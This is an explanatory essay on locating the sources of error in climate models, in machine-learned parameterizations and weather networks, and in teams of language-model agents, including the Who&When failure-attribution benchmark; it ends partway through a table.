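### Parameterizations and tuning

A box in the atmosphere is often 100 kilometres or more across, far larger than most clouds. Modellers therefore use parameterizations, which are formulas or small sub-models that estimate the overall effect of small-scale processes from the average conditions in a box. A cloud parameterization, for example, might use a box's temperature and humidity to estimate how much of it is cloudy and how much sunlight the clouds reflect.

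The philosopher Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, writes that climate scientists call a model's large-scale equations the "dynamical core" and the rest of the model "the physics". Modelling groups largely agree on the dynamical core but differ in the physics, which contains many adjustable parameters. A typical cloud scheme has more than two dozen, most with no clear physical meaning. A single parameter may stand for a mixture of processes that the model doesn't simulate separately.

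Tuning means adjusting these parameters so that the model matches observations. Modellers usually judge a setting by its effect on the whole model's output, such as average cloud cover in the tropics, while leaving most other parameters unchanged.

The Community Earth System Model 2 (CESM2), developed at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, has a standard version with grid boxes of about 100 by 140 kilometres at the equator and a coarser version with boxes of about 210 by 280 kilometres. To keep the planet's incoming and outgoing energy in balance in the coarser version, its developers changed two cloud parameters. One was the size at which cloud ice turns into snow, which they cut from 0.5 to 0.2 millimetres. In real clouds that size doesn't depend on a model's grid, so the new value makes sense only as part of the coarser version.

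Tuning can also create compensating errors. Suppose clouds cover half of a region and each square metre of cloud reflects 100 watts, so the region reflects an average of 50 watts per square metre. A model's clouds cover only 40% of the region, so a modeller brightens them to 125 watts, which brings the average back to 50 (0.4 × 125). If warming then reduces cloud cover by 10 percentage points in both, the real average falls by 10 watts, to 40, but the model's falls by 12.5, to 37.5 (0.3 × 125). The model therefore lets in too much extra sunlight and exaggerates the warming.

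### Clouds and the direction of ocean heat

O'Loughlin and colleagues, who proposed the idea of component-level understanding, argue that climate models have earned trust partly because scientists can sometimes trace their successes and failures to particular components. One of their examples, *Cloud-radiative effects on implied oceanic energy transports* (Gleckler, Randall and colleagues, 1995), examined 15 atmosphere models from the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), in which many groups ran their models under the same conditions.

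Every AMIP group used observed sea surface temperatures instead of simulating the ocean. But modellers planned to connect the AMIP models to ocean models later, so the researchers calculated how much heat ocean currents would have to carry to keep those temperatures steady.

If the ocean south of some latitude loses 1 petawatt (a million billion watts) more through its surface than it gains, currents must bring in 1 petawatt from the north. In a later paper, Gleckler (2004), in *On the Sensitivity of Atmospheric Model Implied Ocean Heat Transport*, gives the heat carried north across latitude φ as

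T(φ) = 2πa² ∫ [N(φ′) − α] cos φ′ dφ′

The integral runs from the South Pole to φ. Here a is the Earth's radius, N is the net heat entering the ocean at each latitude, weighted by how much of that latitude is ocean, and α is the global average of N. Subtracting α ensures that the total comes to zero at the North Pole, where there is nowhere further for heat to go. N has four parts:

N = sunlight + infrared radiation + latent heat + sensible heat

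Latent heat is mainly what the ocean loses when water evaporates, and sensible heat is what it exchanges with the air by direct contact.

Estimates based on observations indicate that the ocean carries more than 1 petawatt of heat towards the pole in each hemisphere. But in many of the models, the ocean in the Southern Hemisphere carried heat north, towards the equator.

Gleckler and colleagues suspected that the errors came from the models' clouds, because an earlier comparison had found that models disagreed considerably about how clouds affect the planet's energy. They measured this effect as the difference between the radiation balance at the top of the atmosphere and what it would be under clear skies. Satellite measurements showed that clouds in many of the models blocked too much sunlight at low latitudes. The tropical ocean therefore absorbed too little heat and had less to carry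 towards the poles.

The researchers then replaced the modelled cloud effects with the satellite values and recalculated the heat transport. In most of the models, heat in the Southern Hemisphere now flowed south, as it should.

This resembles a substitution test, but the researchers corrected stored results without rerunning the models, so winds, humidity and evaporation still reflected the wrong clouds. They also replaced the clouds' effects rather than a cloud parameterization. Clouds can block too much sunlight because the cloud parameterization is faulty or because another parameterization supplies it with air that is too moist. O'Loughlin and colleagues conclude that the study isolated the cloud components as the cause, which is a stronger conclusion than this test supports.

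The study also left open the possibility that evaporation was another important source of error. Gleckler and colleagues had argued that errors in sunlight under clear skies mattered much less than cloud errors, and Gleckler confirmed this in 2004 with 17 newer models. The 2004 paper also ruled out infrared radiation and sensible heat as comparable causes, but not evaporation. A 1998 study of one American model had found that its implied ocean transport improved largely because a new convection scheme reduced evaporation in the tropics.

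Gleckler tested this by correcting either the sunlight reaching the sea surface or the latent heat leaving it. The implied transport was about as sensitive to errors in latent heat as to errors in clouds, although the surface observations were less reliable than the satellite ones. A model could also get the right transport from errors that cancelled out, such as too little sunlight and too little evaporation. Gleckler concluded that the two kinds of error are closely intertwined and that scientists may have to separate them one model at a time.

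### A model that made the last ice age too cold

Researchers diagnosing CESM2 were studying a single model, so they could change its parts and rerun it. They were investigating its equilibrium climate sensitivity, how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. This was 5.6 °C in CESM2, up from 2.0 to 4.0 °C in earlier versions of the model and well above the range that major assessments consider likely.

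CESM2 showed little sign of a fault when compared with observations of the recent climate. It reproduced twentieth-century warming well and did better than its predecessor on many other measures, including the amount of liquid water in clouds over the Southern Ocean. But two errors that offset each other could have produced the good match with past warming. Greenhouse gases warmed the planet during that century, while aerosols, tiny particles in the air, cooled it, so a model that overreacts to both can still get the net warming about right.

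The last ice age was a harder test. Estimates from natural records of sea temperature put the planet about 5.6 °C colder at the coldest point, about 21,000 years ago, than before industrialization (95% range 4.4 to 6.8 °C). *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) reports that CESM2 simulated a planet more than 11 °C colder. The paper attributes the excess to the new atmosphere model, in which changes in the sunlight reflected by clouds amplified the cooling too strongly.

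That narrowed the search to clouds, but several of the cloud schemes were new, so researchers put the old ones back one at a time. They ran each version for 100 simulated years under ice-age and pre-industrial conditions, then doubled the carbon dioxide in each, with a simplified ocean, to find its sensitivity. They used the coarser grid to save computing time, and on this grid the standard version cooled by 9.0 °C.

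| Version of the atmosphere model | Ice-age cooling | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CESM2 | 9.0 °C | 6.1 °C |
| All old cloud schemes | 6.3 °C | 3.7 °C |
| Old turbulence and shallow-convection schemes | 8.9 °C | 6.2 °C |
| Old microphysics | 6.3 °C | 4.3 °C |
| Old ice nucleation | 5.9 °C | 3.8 °C |
| New schemes without the cap on ice crystals | 6.9 °C | 5.0 °C |
| New schemes with shorter time steps | 8.2 °C | 4.8 °C |
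| New schemes with both changes | 6.4 °C | 4.0 °C |

Restoring the old schemes for turbulence and shallow convection, both plausible causes of the error, made almost no difference. Restoring the old microphysics, which governs how droplets and ice crystals grow and fall, brought the cooling within the estimated range. Restoring the old scheme for ice nucleation, the first formation of crystals, did too. The researchers kept vegetation fixed, so it could not account for the differences. They also did not retune the ice-age runs after each swap, so new parameter settings could not explain the improvement.

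The researchers found an inappropriate cap on the number of ice crystals in the new microphysics. Without the cap, clouds contained more ice. This affects sensitivity because warming turns some cloud ice into liquid droplets, which reflect more sunlight and offset part of the warming. A model with too little ice underestimates this offset. The researchers also shortened the microphysics time steps from ten minutes to 75 seconds. With both changes, the model simulated a realistic ice age and had a sensitivity of about 4 °C.

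The ice age was used to guide these repairs, so the improved ice-age results are not an independent test of them. Modern observations are a better check, and the repaired model still matched twentieth-century warming and important features of present-day clouds. Its clouds also responded about 20% less strongly to aerosols, which fits the suspicion that exaggerated warming and exaggerated cooling had been cancelling each other out in the original model.

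The swaps also show a strong interaction between the new microphysics and ice nucleation schemes. Restoring the old microphysics alone reduced the ice-age cooling by 2.7 °C, and restoring the old ice nucleation alone reduced it by 3.1 °C. If these effects were independent, they would add up to 5.8 °C, but restoring all the old cloud schemes reduced the cooling by only 2.7 °C. The excess cooling seems to have required both new schemes, so removing either was enough to prevent it. The effects of the two repairs were nearly additive, reducing the cooling by 2.1 and 0.8 °C separately and by 2.6 °C together.

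### The Duhem-Quine problem

A failed test does not by itself show which assumption is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine. A hypothesis implies a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, such as how the measuring instruments work. Suppose a hypothesis H and assumptions A and B together imply a result P. If P does not occur, we can conclude only that at least one of H, A and B is false.

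In CESM2's simulation of the ice age, H could be the claim that the model's clouds are realistic, A that the researchers gave it the right ice sheets and greenhouse gases, and B that the temperatures inferred from natural records are right. The excess cooling alone does not show which claim is false, so someone determined to defend the model's clouds could blame the ice sheets it was given.

Further tests made that defence much less plausible. The versions of the model with old microphysics or ice nucleation cooled by a realistic amount. Errors in the ice sheets or greenhouse gases can't explain why the versions differed, because every version received the same ones. CESM2 also produced too much warming in simulations of two warm periods, about 50 million and 3 million years ago. Errors in the temperature records could explain all these results only if the ice age was much colder than the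 evidence indicates and the warm periods were much warmer.

A model's success in a test is also hard to interpret. Jebeile and Barberousse, who apply Duhem's problem to models, point out that scientists can adjust a model to fit the available data even if it rests on questionable hypotheses. CESM2's good match with twentieth-century warming illustrates this difficulty.

### The case against locating errors

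Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to gain "analytic understanding" of climate models, which means identifying how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures.

One reason is fuzzy modularity. The modules of a climate model keep changing each other's inputs, so they can't each finish their task before the results are combined, as they could in a sharply modular system. For example, thicker clouds let less sunlight reach the ground, which then warms less and gives off less moisture, and the drier air forms fewer clouds. A new cloud scheme might also change the simulated climate through its effects on chemistry or vegetation, and testing the scheme alone wouldn't reveal this. Modules are also fuzzy in that developers build and test each one to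 work with those already in the model.

Lenhard and Winsberg also blame kludges, which are clumsy fixes that make a program work but have no good theoretical justification. Lenhard describes engineers who used software whose code they couldn't inspect to simulate an absorption column, a vessel used in chemical processing. They knew the software contained errors, so they altered their own code until the combined program behaved as expected. If the supplier later corrected the software, those alterations could become errors. Developers may also build new parts that depend on a kludge, which makes it hard to remove. Lenhard and Winsberg call this generative entrenchment, a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

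Lenhard argues that tuning and kludges gradually erode modularity in simulations generally. He contrasts such simulations with Simon's parable of two watchmakers, who both make watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. Hora first builds stable groups of ten parts, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. The parable assumes that each group stays the same when it goes into the watch. In a simulation, modellers keep adjusting each module to fit the other modules and their errors, so a module that works well in one model may work badly in another.

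This can also slow progress, because a cloud scheme based on better theory has to compete with an older one that modellers have already tuned. But new schemes sometimes succeed anyway. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe new schemes for low clouds that better represented sharp changes in temperature and humidity, and the turbulence that results when cloud tops cool. Many climate and weather models adopted schemes of this kind, and their simulations of both low clouds and the overall climate improved.

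Lenhard and Winsberg also cite the history of model comparisons. The organizers of AMIP had hoped to attribute each model's strengths and weaknesses to its components, but they conceded in their 1998 review that some errors remained unexplained. Later projects scaled back or postponed the same goal. Lenhard and Winsberg expect climate science to continue to have many models that make different forecasts.

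### How far the examples answer the argument

O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that error diagnosis is clearly possible because scientists do it. Lenhard and Winsberg acknowledge that scientists have tracked down some errors. They call diagnosis "extremely difficult or even impossible", which is consistent with some successes, so the examples refute only the claim that it is impossible.

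O'Loughlin's objection to the historical evidence is more damaging. Lenhard and Winsberg's argument is about the complexity of individual models, but AMIP compared models from 31 groups that differed in many ways at once. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which was to change only one thing at a time when looking for causes. AMIP could not follow this rule, and knowledge of how each model was built and tuned was scattered among many institutions. These difficulties could explain AMIP's limited success even if each group could diagnose its own model.

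Developers working on one model can follow Schneider's rule. When new emissions data made their model too warm, scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research ran it nearly 300 times with different configurations. They traced the change mainly to the cloud schemes, which respond to aerosols.

Scientists comparing several models need other strategies, and O'Loughlin describes some that have worked. One study compared four models that simulated spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Only one model left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of the resulting particles, and its ozone results differed from the others'. The scientists could explain from known chemistry how this omission would affect ozone. Because they were comparing only four models and knew each in detail, their explanation was much more convincing than the difference alone would have been.

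Background knowledge can also suggest the wrong source of error. Another study examined four models that had started from the same code. A statistical comparison grouped them in a way that pointed to differences in how they represented land and radiation, although three used the same scheme for convection (the rising of warm, moist air) and might have been expected to have similar errors. The designers of the captioning system had made the same kind of mistake when they expected the detector to be its main weakness.

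O'Loughlin suggests that modellers compile an "error repertoire", a record of past errors, their causes and how people found them. He also recommends writing down which errors they expect before looking at new results. This would make it harder to invent a plausible explanation afterwards, though modellers would still need to test their explanations.

The dispute is also about what counts as a diagnosis. O'Loughlin objects that Lenhard and Winsberg never make clear what it would take to identify "the extent to which" a sub-model causes an error. A critic could always ask whether the cloud sub-model caused 100% or 50% of the error, so no example would be good enough.

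The ice-age experiments give this question a definite meaning, but the answer depends on the order in which researchers swap the schemes, as in the two-stage example. Whichever scheme they restore first, the old microphysics or the old ice nucleation, accounts for the whole reduction in cooling or slightly more. Lenhard and Winsberg are therefore right that interactions between modules can make it impossible to assign each module a unique share of the error. But the researchers did not need those shares to find the cap on ice crystals, remove it and improve the model.

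Castillo Brache (2022), in *Fixing High-ECS Models*, reconsiders the argument in light of CESM2 and other models with high climate sensitivity. These models represented clouds more realistically than their predecessors, but their sensitivity was less realistic. Castillo Brache accepts that replacing schemes one at a time can do much to overcome the problem, but warns that a repair to the clouds might work only because of compensating factors elsewhere in the model. The checks on the repaired CESM2 make this less likely, but they cannot rule it out, because CESM2's developers had tuned the model to match twentieth-century temperatures.

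Both sides accept that this is a matter of degree. O'Loughlin and colleagues grant that scientists may be unable to fully explain a model's climate sensitivity even when they know that clouds contribute to it. Lenhard grants that holism comes in degrees and that programmers could in principle avoid kludges. They still disagree about how often scientists can locate an error. Published successes cannot settle this, because scientists have less reason to publish a search that found nothing. O'Loughlin reports that several of AMIP's 26 diagnostic subprojects identified sources of error.

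Finding the source of an error probably also depends on what scientists can compare the model with. The CESM2 researchers had an older version that simulated the ice age well, so they could look for the fault among the changes made since then. If every version has the same error, restoring an old scheme won't remove it. Scientists then need observations to replace a component's output, as Gleckler and colleagues had for clouds, but such observations are scarce for many small-scale processes.

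## Machine-learned parts inside climate models

Observations of small-scale processes are scarce, but simulations can fill some of the gaps. A model with grid boxes a few kilometres wide can simulate large storm clouds directly instead of estimating their effects. Such a model is too slow to simulate decades of climate, but a few weeks of simulation yield millions of examples of how clouds behave. Researchers use these examples to train a machine-learned replacement for one or more parameterizations in a coarser climate model, called the host model.

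The learned component's inputs and outputs are physical quantities, and the fine-resolution simulation supplies a correct value for each output. Researchers can therefore measure the accuracy of the component's outputs in detail before they run the whole model. Several groups have found that the whole model can still crash even when the component scores well on its own.

### From stored data to a running model

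Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics*, started with a 40-day global simulation on a 3-kilometre grid and averaged its results over boxes 200 kilometres across, the size used by their host model. The host model could already calculate the effects of wind, turbulence and radiation under clear skies. The learned component had to supply the rest:

target = total rate of change − rate the host model already accounts for

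For example, if the air in a box warms by 5 °C a day in the fine simulation, but the host model without clouds would cool it by 2 °C a day, the target is 7 °C a day of heating. The component receives the temperature and humidity at every height above one point on the map, the sun's angle, and a few facts about the surface. It returns heating and moistening rates for each height.

In offline testing, researchers compare the machine-learned component's predicted heating and moistening rates with stored targets held out of the training data. Every input comes from the stored simulation, so a bad prediction doesn't affect the next input. In online testing, the host model applies the predicted rates, moves the air and passes the result back to the component at the next step, so a mistake changes the component's later inputs.

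### How small errors build up

The host model in Yu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *ClimSim-Online*, advances 20 minutes at a time, which makes 26,280 steps in a simulated year. Suppose a learned component makes the air 0.0001 °C too warm at each step. The total error then follows the rule

next error = (1 + r) × current error + 0.0001

where r describes how the rest of the model responds to air that is too warm.

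| Response of the rest of the model | r | Temperature error |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 0.1% of the error at each step | −0.001 | Levels off at 0.1 °C |
| Leaves the error alone | 0 | 2.6 °C after a year |
| Amplifies the error by 0.1% at each step | +0.001 | Passes 10 °C after 64 days |

An offline test would measure the same error of 0.0001 °C in all three cases. If the errors were random and unrelated instead of always warm, they would mostly cancel, and with r at 0 the typical total after a year would be about 0.016 °C.

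The errors of real components also change in size as the simulation runs. As the simulated atmosphere drifts, it can reach states unlike any in the training data, where the component's predictions are worse. Those predictions push the atmosphere even further from the training data.

Yu and colleagues ran three versions of a simple neural network online, and all three simulations crashed within two months. They then tried a U-Net, which is better suited to vertical patterns in the atmosphere, and gave it information from previous time steps. It scored higher offline, and all its simulations completed the year, but their errors grew after a few months as the model formed unrealistic clouds that did not appear in the training data.

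Adding rules about cloud physics, such as forbidding liquid cloud at temperatures where it should be frozen, kept the global temperature error at around 2 °C. Even a perfect component would have left some error, because weather is chaotic. The researchers estimated this unavoidable error by rerunning the original physical model from the same starting point and letting tiny rounding differences grow.

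### Better offline, worse online

Brenowitz and colleagues trained two components on the same data, a small neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The neural network had the higher R² at every height, so an engineer going by that score would have chosen it. But in a ten-day forecast, the simulation using the neural network crashed after about seven days, while the one using the random forest finished.

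Until the crash, the network gave the best online forecasts of a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns. The forest predicted moisture best for a few days, but then its simulated atmosphere began to dry out. Unfamiliar weather is unlikely to have started the trouble, because the forecast covered dates also used for training.

Brenowitz and colleagues suggest that the random forest remained stable because it can only return averages of values in its training data. It therefore cannot predict more heating than the largest value in that data for any input, whereas a neural network has no such limit. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by limiting the network's outputs.

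Yuval and O'Gorman (2020), in *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling*, found a different mismatch using only random forests. They simulated an ocean-covered planet on a 12-kilometre grid, then trained forests for coarser grids of 48 to 384 kilometres. On a 96-kilometre grid without a forest, the model merged two tropical rain belts into one much stronger belt. With the forest, it produced both belts and ran stably for 1,000 days.

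The forests for coarser grids had higher R² and smaller errors offline, but those for finer grids better reproduced average rainfall at each latitude online. The 48-kilometre version produced the best simulated climate despite having the worst offline score.

Yuval and O'Gorman explain this by dividing the target into a predictable part and a random part. The average conditions in a box determine only some of what its clouds do. In a small box, the outcome depends a lot on whether a particular storm happens to be there. A large box contains many clouds, so much of this randomness averages out.

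For example, suppose the predictable part has a variance of 1 and the random part a variance of 3 on the fine grid. A forest that estimates the predictable part with an error variance of 0.1 still misses all of the random part, so its R² is 1 − 3.1/4 = 0.23. Suppose a second forest works on boxes eight times as wide, each covering 64 of the small ones. If the random parts in the small boxes are unrelated, averaging cuts their variance to 3/64, or about 0.05. Even if this forest's error variance for the predictable part is 0.2, twice the first forest's, its R² is 1 − 0.25/1.05 = 0.76.

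The two scores are for different targets. To compare them fairly, we can average the first forest's predictions over the large boxes. If the predictable part and the first forest's error in predicting it are the same throughout each large box, the first forest's R² rises to 1 − 0.15/1.05 = 0.86, which is better than the second forest's 0.76.

Yuval and O'Gorman made this kind of comparison with their own forests by averaging the 48-kilometre forest's predictions over 384-kilometre boxes. The errors were substantially smaller than those of the forest trained for the 384-kilometre grid. This supports their explanation, although R² was still higher for the coarser forest on some outputs. Going from a 96-kilometre grid to a 48-kilometre one also brought no improvement in extreme rainfall.

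### Testing thousands of networks

Each of these comparisons involved only a few components, so chance in training could have affected the results. In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 2,970 neural networks and ran each online for up to a year in a model of an ocean-covered planet. They compared a standard design with eight variations, using 330 networks for each design. The table shows the standard design and four of the variations.

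| Design | Offline heating error (°C per day) | Completed the year | Online temperature error | Rank correlation between the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 42.7% | 3.48 °C | 0.86 |
| No information from the previous step | 2.50 | 10.0% | 4.28 °C | 0.31 |
| Trained on absolute instead of squared errors | 1.91 | 75.1% | 4.64 °C | 0.71 |
| No dropout | 1.85 | 28.5% | 2.51 °C | 0.35 |
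| Trained on three climates | 1.93 | 70.0% | 3.24 °C | 0.86 |

Within the standard design, networks with smaller offline errors usually had smaller online errors too. Offline testing is therefore a useful way to choose between networks of that design, at least among those that don't crash. (Lin and colleagues could calculate a year's online error only for runs that finished.)

Offline error is much less reliable for choosing the design itself. Training on absolute errors, which gives less weight to extreme cases, reduced offline error and made crashes rarer, but the runs that finished were less accurate. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, also reduced offline error, but it led to more crashes online and better accuracy in the runs that finished. Training on three climates made no detectable difference offline, but online it made crashes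 rarer and improved accuracy.

Some faults did not show up in offline tests. Ozone affects heating high in the atmosphere, but leaving it out of the network's inputs had no detectable effect on the offline error. The omission raised the online temperature error by 0.21 °C. Oddly, it also made crashes less common, perhaps because the network had one fewer misleading correlation to learn.

Lin and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting the effect of ozone on temperature takes about 384 networks per design, while 29 are enough for the larger effect of dropout. Of all 2,970 networks, the one with the smallest average temperature biases came from a design that crashed more often than the standard one, so someone who tested only a few networks might have chosen that design. The crash reported by Brenowitz and colleagues shows that a better offline score does not guarantee a better simulation,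 but one pair of runs is likewise too few to measure how often simulations with forests run longer than those with neural networks.

### Ten years with learned clouds

In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) achieved much longer runs in ICON, a climate model with realistic continents. They replaced its cloud microphysics scheme with a neural network. They trained the network on data from only 12 days in January, simulated on a 5-kilometre grid, while the host model used an 80-kilometre grid.

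Early versions crashed within days because the network occasionally predicted changes that would leave a box with a negative amount of water. Setting these negative amounts to zero let simulations run for several years. The researchers also limited the predicted changes to the range seen in training for similar conditions, much as a random forest does automatically. With both rules, the model ran for the full ten years.

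The rules typically affected fewer than 0.1% of grid points at any step, so they would probably barely change an average offline score. The crashes are therefore good evidence for the researchers' conclusion that strong offline performance is not enough.

They also support this conclusion with a comparison of ten versions that differed in network size or amount of training data, but those results are more favourable to offline testing. As R² rose from 0.67 to about 0.74, the time before a crash increased from five days to at least ten years, with only one pair of versions out of order. Offline skill ranked the versions well but didn't indicate how long any of them would last. The version that scored 0.733 ran for six years, and the one that scored 0.742 was still running after ten.

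The learned scheme has not yet made the simulated climate more realistic. Global average temperature was close to observations, but clouds covered 68.5% of the planet, compared with 63.5% in observations and 64.4% with the old scheme. The extra cloud reflected too much sunlight. Both versions had far too little cloud ice, which suggests that part of the shortfall comes from elsewhere in ICON.

Sarauer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the excess cloud. The network treats each grid box separately, so it cannot learn how water balances over a whole column of air. It may interact differently with the schemes for convection, radiation and cloud cover. Training only on January data may also have contributed. After tuning, both versions matched January observations equally well, but the learned version was worse in July, with a mismatch score of 0.47 against 0.21 for the other version.

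The researchers call these explanations working hypotheses because they did not run experiments to separate them. They had also tuned the two versions independently, so the versions differed in their settings for convection and other processes as well as in their microphysics. This was fair for comparing their best performance but made the source of the bias harder to find.

The learned scheme removes two adjustable parameters that modellers could otherwise use to hide errors elsewhere, but many other parameters remain. Sarauer and colleagues suspect that tuning those remaining parameters partly compensated for the new scheme's excess cloud.

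### Conservation laws built into a network

Researchers have been better able to explain a model's behaviour when the relevant part performs a known mathematical operation. An ordinary neural network that estimates the effects of convection can predict changes that create or destroy energy or water. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe how Beucler and colleagues added layers that enforce conservation of energy and water and keep the radiation budgets consistent.

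In one version of such a layer, the network predicts every term in a conservation law except one, and the layer calculates that term from the others. If 5 kilograms of water evaporate into a column of air and 3 kilograms fall out as rain, the column must gain 2 kilograms, assuming that no water enters or leaves through the sides. The layer makes the numbers balance even when the predicted rainfall is wrong.

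Beucler and colleagues compared this network, which has conservation layers, with an unconstrained one and with a third that was penalized during training for breaking the conservation laws. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate that supplied the training data, but the least accurate in a climate 4 °C warmer. Its score on a measure of how badly a network broke the laws rose from 458 to about 300,000 in the warmer climate, while the score of the network with conservation layers stayed below 10⁻⁸.

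O'Loughlin and colleagues count this as component-level understanding because a particular layer explains why the network conserves energy. The network also predicted overall energy changes more accurately than competing models, and its margin over each was closely related to how much energy that model created or destroyed. But the penalized network also did well in the warmer climate, without any special layer. The results are therefore stronger evidence for obeying the laws than for building them into the architecture. The layer's advantage is that it is guaranteed to keep working on unfamiliar data, whereas a penalty during training is not.

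A conservation rule can still cause errors if it is applied at the wrong scale. When Sarauer and colleagues forced their network to conserve water within each grid box, the simulation stayed stable, but clouds formed at the wrong heights. The old scheme had conserved water over the whole column, which allows for rain falling from one box to the next.

### A flat map of a round planet

The other case is FourCastNet, an early neural network that replaces the whole weather simulation. According to O'Loughlin and colleagues, instability limited its forecasts to less than ten days. The part at fault was a mathematical operation inside the network, so it was a component only in their looser sense. FourCastNet used a Fourier transform to represent the weather as a combination of waves, adjusted the strengths of the waves, converted them back into a map and repeated the process to forecast further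 ahead.

A standard Fourier transform treats a map as if its opposite edges were joined. This is correct for the eastern and western edges, which meet on a globe, but it also joins the top edge to the bottom, which puts the North Pole next to the South Pole. In *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2023) replaced the flat waves with spherical harmonics, wave patterns that fit the surface of a sphere. Their model remained stable for a simulated year (1,460 six-hour steps).

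The improvement from under ten days to a year overstates the effect of this one replacement, because the new model also differed from FourCastNet in other ways. A better comparison is with a flat-transform model that Bonev and colleagues also tested, which shared many of the new features and was stable for about 25 days. The difference is still large, but it barely showed in short forecasts. After five days, one standard accuracy score was 0.873 for the best spherical model and 0.868 for the best flat one.

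The location of the errors supports this diagnosis. If joining the poles causes the errors, they should be worst near the poles, and in the improved flat model they did grow towards the poles. McCabe, Harrington and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence in *Towards Stability of Autoregressive Neural Operators*. They measured how much FourCastNet's wind prediction at the North Pole depended on each point in the input and found that it was highly sensitive to conditions at the South Pole. When they rearranged the map so that each line of longitude continued over the pole and down the other side, this false connection and the growing errors near the poles disappeared.

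But McCabe and colleagues identified a second cause, called aliasing. Waves that are too short for a grid appear on it as longer waves. On a circle of eight points, for example, a wave with six crests has the same values as a wave with two. Squaring a wave with three crests produces one with six, which then appears on the grid as a wave with two. Neural networks repeatedly apply operations that create such short waves, and the resulting errors can build up from step to step.

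The standard design made these errors hard to remove, because some of the data bypassed the network's adjustable filters. McCabe and colleagues rearranged the network so that a filter always followed the operations that create short waves. Together with their other changes, this produced detailed weather forecasts out to 100 days. In their tests on a simpler simulation of fluid flow, two existing models designed for spheres still developed growing errors, so correct geometry alone was not enough to prevent them.

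The two repairs are compatible, since several faults can contribute to the same crash. Bonev and colleagues found that changing the transform was enough to keep their design stable for a year, but this doesn't show that the flat transform was FourCastNet's only fault. FourCastNet's errors appeared all over the map, not just near the poles.

In both cases, engineers could specify what the part should do without referring to the rest of the model. They could then check whether the layer balanced the water or the transform joined the poles. Kästner and colleagues say most learned components lack this kind of specification. Researchers could also predict a particular symptom from each fault, such as missing energy or errors near the poles, and look for it before attempting a repair.

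The same difference helps explain why Sarauer and colleagues could trace ICON's crashes but not its excess cloud. A negative amount of water is wrong whatever the other components are doing. Whether a cloud scheme produces too much cloud depends partly on the air it receives, which depends on convection, radiation and the scheme's own earlier outputs.

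## Teams of language-model agents and the search for the step that failed

Teams of AI agents exchange ordinary sentences, whereas the parts of a climate model exchange heating rates and humidity, which few people can judge by eye. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code, and use the results to decide what to do next. Each agent in a team has its own role. In Magentic-One, a team designed by people, a central orchestrator plans the work and gives tasks to agents that browse the web or write code. CaptainAgent instead assembles a new team for each task.

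The agents' messages form a transcript that anyone can read, so faults seem like they should be easy to find. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked how much someone could earn by collecting bottles, based on Wikipedia. At step 6, the validation agent used an assumed price instead of the one the team had extracted, and the run never recovered.

This mistake is obvious once someone points to step 6. Finding it without help means checking the price, and every other claim in the transcript, against earlier messages. A bad plan or a wrong initial assumption may also become visible only when later work fails, as *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) notes.

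### The earliest mistake that decided the outcome

Failure attribution means naming the component or step responsible for a failed output. Much of the research on agent teams uses a definition from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 teams, some designed by people and some assembled by an algorithm. Experts read each transcript and labelled one agent and one step as responsible. They marked uncertain cases and settled them through discussion.

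The label refers to the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Then

decisive step = the smallest t for which Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

This describes a substitution test, but the experts did not rerun the teams. They judged from the transcript what would have happened.

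Agent accuracy is the share of failures for which a judge names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it names the right step. If the validation agent in the bottle example had also written steps 9 and 12, a judge that blamed step 9 would name the right agent but the wrong step.

The Who&When paper tests three ways for a language model to do the experts' job. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole transcript and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the transcript one step at a time and stops at the first step it identifies as the decisive mistake. In binary search, it chooses the half of the transcript it judges to contain the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. For a 32-step transcript, binary search takes five rounds (2⁵ = 32), while the step-by-step method can take up to 32.

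The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Reading everything at once worked best for naming the agent, going step by step worked best for naming the step, and binary search generally fell in between. Each method has an obvious weakness. A model that reads everything has to compare many steps at once, and one that goes step by step has to judge each action before seeing its consequences. In a binary search, one wrong choice discards the half that contains the mistake.

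### Why the agent is easier to name than the step

Part of the difference comes from the number of possible answers. In a transcript with four agents and 29 steps, a random guess has a 25% chance of naming the right agent and about a 3% chance of naming the right step.

Some agents also fail far more often than others. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* attributes about half of the failures in its own collection to agents that interact with the outside world or carry out concrete operations, such as browsing the web or editing code. A judge that always blamed the web-browsing agent would therefore be right fairly often without examining the failure.

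*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen 7B, a small model, identified the right agent in 46.4% of Who&When's longer transcripts but the right step in none of them. Identifying only the agent would be little help to an engineer, who would still have to search through everything that agent had written.

Zheng and colleagues also tested much stronger models. The table shows these models' accuracy on transcripts from teams assembled by an algorithm (9 steps long on average) and from teams designed by hand (29 steps).

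| Model | Agent, short transcripts | Step, short transcripts | Agent, long transcripts | Step, long transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
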